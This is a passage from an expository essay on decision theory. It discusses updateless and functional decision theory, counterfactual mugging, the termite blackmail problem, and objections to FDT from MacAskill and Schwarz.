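After conceding that TDT failed in the mugging, Yudkowsky suggested in the same thread that reflective consistency might force agents to accept Dai's theory, unless someone found an even simpler algorithm that gave the same behaviour. He called this "a huge bullet to bite". For example, suppose a coin toss determines how many copies of you wake up. One copy wakes in a red room either way, but on heads a googolplex of other copies also wake in green rooms. If you think of yourself as a random member of whichever group exists, waking in a red room is overwhelming evidence for tails. An updateless agent still bets as if the odds were even, because its choice on seeing red affects exactly one copy in each case.

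Others were less surprised. Nesov saw the idea as ordinary expected utility applied to a strategy instead of a single decision. Drescher had discussed a similar case in his book *Good and Real* (2006), in which an agent should give up $1,000 even though it can see that the large box is empty. He noted that such a sacrifice is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome happens in some branch of reality, because the original odds then describe something physical. Another participant had noticed the rule months earlier but hadn't published it, partly because it didn't explain how to reason about algorithms that refer to each other's outputs.

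Drescher's remark points to the main objection. With an ordinary coin, the agent who pays $100 knows that the payment benefits no one who exists. One-boxers at least end up richer, but everyone who pays in counterfactual mugging ends up $100 poorer than if they had refused. Payers do better on average only if the average includes people whose coin landed heads.

A defender might answer that the same is true of the visible boxes, where anyone looking at a full box would get $1,000 more by taking both. But there, the way an agent decides affects how likely it is to be in the favourable position. Out of a hundred people who would take one box, 99 see a full box, compared with only one out of a hundred who would take both. In the mugging, the agent's decision has no bearing on the coin, so Omega asks half of the payers and half of the refusers. An agent could therefore accept the argument for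 paying the driver and still refuse Omega, as a timeless agent does.

An updateless agent also needs starting beliefs, and it isn't obvious whose they should be. Dai considered using those of the agent's creator, so that the agent would do whatever the creator would have written in an enormous table of inputs and outputs. A participant asked what should happen if Omega had made its prediction before the creator began writing. A creator who followed CDT would see no benefit in an instruction to pay, because it couldn't affect a prediction already made. Dai agreed that the agent would then refuse. He also conjectured that an agent built this way would be equivalent to a timeless one if its creator followed TDT, but would defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if its creator followed CDT. An updateless agent's choices therefore depend on the point of view of whoever chose its starting beliefs.

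The problem gets harder if Omega uses a digit of pi in place of a coin. An agent that has calculated the digit would have to keep acting as if the digit were unknown. It can't ignore everything it has calculated, since it needs calculations to compare its options, and the theory has no rule for which results to ignore. Yudkowsky put this case first on a list of things that still needed checking.

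Choosing whole policies also takes a great deal of computation. An agent that receives 20 yes-or-no signals has about a million possible inputs, so even with two acts it has about 2 to the power of a million policies to compare. For simplicity, Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search, and he expected a real agent to find a cleverer method.

### What functional decision theory kept and changed

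Soares and Fallenstein later treated policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate insights. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), which draws on both. They describe it as a new theory and mention TDT and UDT among several earlier ideas that resemble it.

From TDT they kept the central step of intervening on the output of the agent's own decision function. They also kept Yudkowsky's neutrality about whether abstract computations exist. Unlike the 2010 paper, theirs states the rule as an equation. In simplified notation, with F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function on observations x:

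FDT: U(a) = E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

The full version also lists the agent's probabilities and graph as inputs to F, so the agent's model contains a variable whose name refers to the model itself. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build such self-describing structures without paradox.

FDT differs from TDT mainly in how it treats observations. The reconstructed formula for TDT conditions on the observation s. In FDT, the observation appears only inside F(x), where it determines which variable the agent sets. An agent that sees a full box sets F(full), and one that sees an empty box sets F(empty). Neither revises the probabilities of anything else in the graph. The agent can therefore suppose that it would have seen something different if it had chosen differently.

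This removes the ambiguity in the hitchhiker problem. The agent sets F(in the city) and calculates an expected value of −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, whatever it had expected itself to do. In counterfactual mugging, it sets F(tails), gives the coin its original odds, and pays. FDT therefore has the benefits of not updating but is also open to the objections to it.

A blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein shows why it matters where the observation is placed. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. The homeowner receives the letter, which explains all this.

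Given the letter, paying implies that there are no termites, and refusing implies that there are. An evidential agent pays to get the good news, even if it knows its own motives perfectly, so the tickle defence can't help it. A timeless agent that sets L and then conditions on the letter makes the same mistake. It calculates a loss of $1,000 for paying and $1,000,000 for refusing, although paying does nothing about termites. An agent following FDT doesn't condition on the letter. If t is the original probability of termites, then

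cost of being an agent that pays = $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t)

cost of being an agent that refuses = $1,000,000t

It refuses, and so does a timeless agent that recomputes whether the letter would have arrived. Yudkowsky's additional instruction is therefore needed for more than the Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

An agent using the published equation still chooses one act at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The labelled pumps are such a problem, and there the published equation leaves the uncertain q in place.

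### What it left undefined

The equation requires a graph that already shows what depends on the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any statement, even a logically false one, and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they take the graph as given and reuse Pearl's do-operator. They say that learning such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They also mention a hope for an evidential version that would condition on logical facts, much as Dai's did, but that version would need conditional probabilities for statements the agent can prove false.

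To get around the difficulty, they consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which at least describes something possible. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has examined the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicted its real function had predicted the other one instead. That again means supposing that a function has outputs it doesn't have.

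Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people can often tell when someone is predicting them. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because a mathematician usually wants to know what the conjecture's falsity would imply, whereas an agent wants to know which facts to hold fixed. Drescher's digit of pi example showed that these can differ. FDT gets that case right only because somebody drew the graph without an arrow from the agent's function to the digit.

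### Critics of the shared foundations

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill directs his best-known objection at agents that imagine observations different from their own. An agent must take one of two boxes. It can see that the left box holds a bomb, which will burn it to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one, and would have left both empty otherwise. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends the left box, because an agent that would take it almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill thinks an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the better outcome.

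The objection also applies to TDT if the agent recomputes known consequences, since the bomb is downstream of L, but not if the agent holds the bomb fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same kind of advice in a less gruesome case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop the release of information that would cost the agent $1,000,000, and wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so their agent refuses. It does so even while holding the letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000.

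By the same arithmetic, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. This is a good reason to want, before the prediction, to be an agent that takes the left box. MacAskill would not accept it as a reason for an agent already looking at the bomb, because he denies that the merits of a policy can outweigh a certain and terrible result. The case is harder for FDT than the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer doesn't know what is in the box and expects to gain.

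Wolfgang Schwarz argues against the shared node with a different example. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A timeless agent that recomputes its own existence reaches the same conclusion.

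A defender of FDT can say that comparing the happiness of people who exist is misleading, because people whose families all follow the opposite advice rarely exist. But a son who follows causal decision theory exists and avoids the misery if his father followed FDT. He does better because his theory differs from his father's, just as a causal player does better when Omega has simulated a timeless agent. Whether the example counts against FDT depends on whether such problems are fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal test for fairness.

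MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where an ordinary one shows a minus. Nothing in the machine determines whether it is computing the negative of each answer or the same answer in a notation where the sign means the opposite.

This example is only a small problem for a graph with logical nodes. An observer who sees 669186 on an ordinary display can predict −669186 on the foreign one, so both displays can have an arrow from OP whatever the minus sign means. The third pump, which always did the opposite of the other two, needed no shared meaning either. The objection is stronger when two processes are only roughly alike, as with the cousins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the choice of description can then determine whether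 the graph has an arrow at all. FDT inherited that problem from TDT unchanged.
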